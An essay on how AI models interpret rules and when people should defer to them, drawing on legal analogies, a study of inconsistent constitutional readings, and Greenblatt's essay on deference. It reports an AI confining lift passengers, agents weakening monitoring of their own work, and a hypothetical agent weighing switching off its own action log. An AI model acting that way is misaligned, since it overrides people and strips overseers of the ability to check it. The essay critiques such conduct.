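Lord Cottenham's stake in the outcome was enough reason to set aside his ruling. A model's record provides little reassurance when the model has a stake in the answer, because that record comes mostly from questions in which it had no stake. A model that answers 99 per cent of tax questions correctly may still misread the rules that limit what it can do.

AI systems increasingly interpret such rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022 for training models on a written "constitution". A model answers a request, a copy of it criticises the answer using one of the constitution's principles, and the model revises the answer. Anthropic then trains the model on the revisions. The model's reading of the principles therefore shapes its behaviour,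 and there is no higher court to correct a bad reading.

He and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong, in which GPT-4 controlled a lift. It had to follow the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction. Passengers had told it about a lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple got in and asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later released them on the grounds that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

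To measure the problem, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for Claude. They then used five models from Alibaba, Meta and Google to judge whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model's verdict differed from the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent.

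The researchers then borrowed two remedies from law. The first was to tell all five models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly or according to its broad purpose. They tested twelve methods based on those courts use, applying them to the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations. The models usually disagreed less when they shared a method, but which methods helped depended on the rule.

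The other remedy was to have a model rewrite unclear rules, as a legislature might. A single model then judged replies under each of the twelve methods, and the researchers scored the disagreement from 0, when all twelve judgments agreed, to 1, when they split evenly. One rule originally required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and similar cruelty. The new version prohibited replies that "promote or condone" them, and the score fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the rewriting seems to have produced agreement partly by requiring less. For example, a reply about baking bread clearly does not condone torture, but it is much less clear that it discourages torture.

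He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent readings may not match what a rule's author intended. The models they tested were fairly small, and stronger ones may agree more often, but they could still agree on a reading that favors them. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of AI agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring of their own work.

An AI agent may have a cause of its own even though it keeps no money from fines, as the College of Physicians did. If developers have trained it to finish tasks, it may favour readings that let it finish them, which can distort its judgement much as money would. Like anyone who follows a rule, an agent also has to interpret it. Drivers decide for themselves what "drive carefully" means, and they could not get anywhere if they had to ask a court first. But they do not get the final say when someone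 accuses them of breaking the rule.

Douglas and colleagues applied a similar principle to themselves. They had held back OpenAI's material while they checked it, and still thought such delays were useful. But they decided that a policy of delay "should not be set by the group that applies it", so they released the rest, marked as unassessed, until physicists could discuss the matter.

### When people can no longer afford to refuse

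All of this assumes that people can choose whether to defer. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, argues that refusing to defer will become difficult as AI improves, because anyone who insists on making every decision personally will fall behind competitors who do not. Greenblatt is mainly concerned with extreme deference, in which AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing the dangers of AI and choosing a strategy.

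Greenblatt sets demanding conditions for this to go well:

- The AIs must not be secretly working against the people who rely on them.
- They must do good work in those people's interests even on vague, confusing tasks where nobody can properly check the result.
- They must be wise, which includes reasoning well about subjects where they get little feedback.
- They must remain open to correction by a group of humans or an institution that humans run. Humans should also keep the long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

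Greenblatt would start with AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires, because more capable ones are harder to oversee. People could defer to these AIs on some tasks and keep others for themselves. Greenblatt hopes that trustworthy AIs would make their successors even more trustworthy. Given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over other dangers, Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance of success above 90 per cent, but warns that deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and that having more time would be much better.

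The argument from competition plausibly explains why people will defer to AIs, but it doesn't give the AIs a right to be obeyed. It therefore leaves open Estlund's question of what makes an expert the boss. Greenblatt partly answers that question by leaving humans the power to correct the AIs, but people who can no longer follow the work may not know when to use that power. The second condition is also hard to test, because evidence that AIs work honestly on tasks people can't check has to come largely from tasks people can check. And if AIs decide whether their successors are trustworthy, they are judging something close to their own case.

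### Three cases

A woman who takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks a model whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. Ibuprofen can raise the amount of lithium in the blood to a dangerous level, so a good model will warn her and suggest that she ask about another painkiller. Nobody needs authority to settle this, because the drugs interact the same way whatever anyone decides. She can check the warning in the leaflet or with a pharmacist. She may want compensation if the answer is wrong, but she would much rather it were right. Medicine needs people who can discover such interactions, but her guessing for herself does not help them maintain that skill.

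The remaining dangers are that the model might give everyone who asks the same wrong answer, or that its owner might take money from a drug company. If independent tests cover questions like hers and the model flags questions it cannot answer reliably, she has good reason to defer to it. These conditions are close to Lange's. The model's knowledge of drugs still does not give it authority over how much pain she should put up with.

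Suppose a statute gives paid leave to anyone caring for a relative whom they "live with". A man spends four nights a week at his sick mother's flat and three at his own, and his employer refuses him leave. A model could predict what a court would do, perhaps better than his lawyer. But if the legislature never considered people with two homes, there may be no right answer for even a more accurate model to find. Someone has to choose, and whoever loses should be able to see why and to appeal.

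Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, warns against accepting a model's reading as the settled meaning of a text when the model gives no sources or alternatives. He would treat the reading as a candidate, which a person who can answer for the choice may adopt or reject. A judge could therefore ask the model for the best case for each side and give its arguments the kind of weight that *Skidmore* allows for an agency's. She would keep practising interpretation herself, and judges elsewhere could try the other reading before a higher court chose between them. The employer's own software should not decide the matter, since the employer pays for the leave.

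But the man may not be able to afford to go to court. A quick ruling from an independent model, with a right of appeal to a judge, might serve him better than no ruling, even if a court would be more careful. He would then have a reason to accept the model's decision for now, but not to believe that its reading is the only correct one.

In the last case, a manager tells an AI agent to cut the cost of running the company's computers. The agent finds that the program recording its own actions is one of the most expensive, and has to decide whether the instruction allows it to switch that program off. The wording could cover this. But without the record, nobody could check what the agent did next, and the manager would have to answer for a choice she did not know about. If the agent regularly settled such questions alone, she would soon lose track of how her own systems worked. Copies of the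 agent in other companies might all read similar instructions the same way. The agent would also be deciding the limits of its own power, and Chief Justice Roberts thought deference to an agency was least appropriate on that kind of question.

An agent that asked about every word would be useless, so it has to interpret most of its instructions itself. It should ask when a reading would give it more power or make its work harder to check. Greater skill with language would not remove the need to ask. Joshua could refuse to listen to God, the law's author, because he believed that God had given the law to its readers. The manager still has the authority to say what her instruction means, and the agent can ask her.
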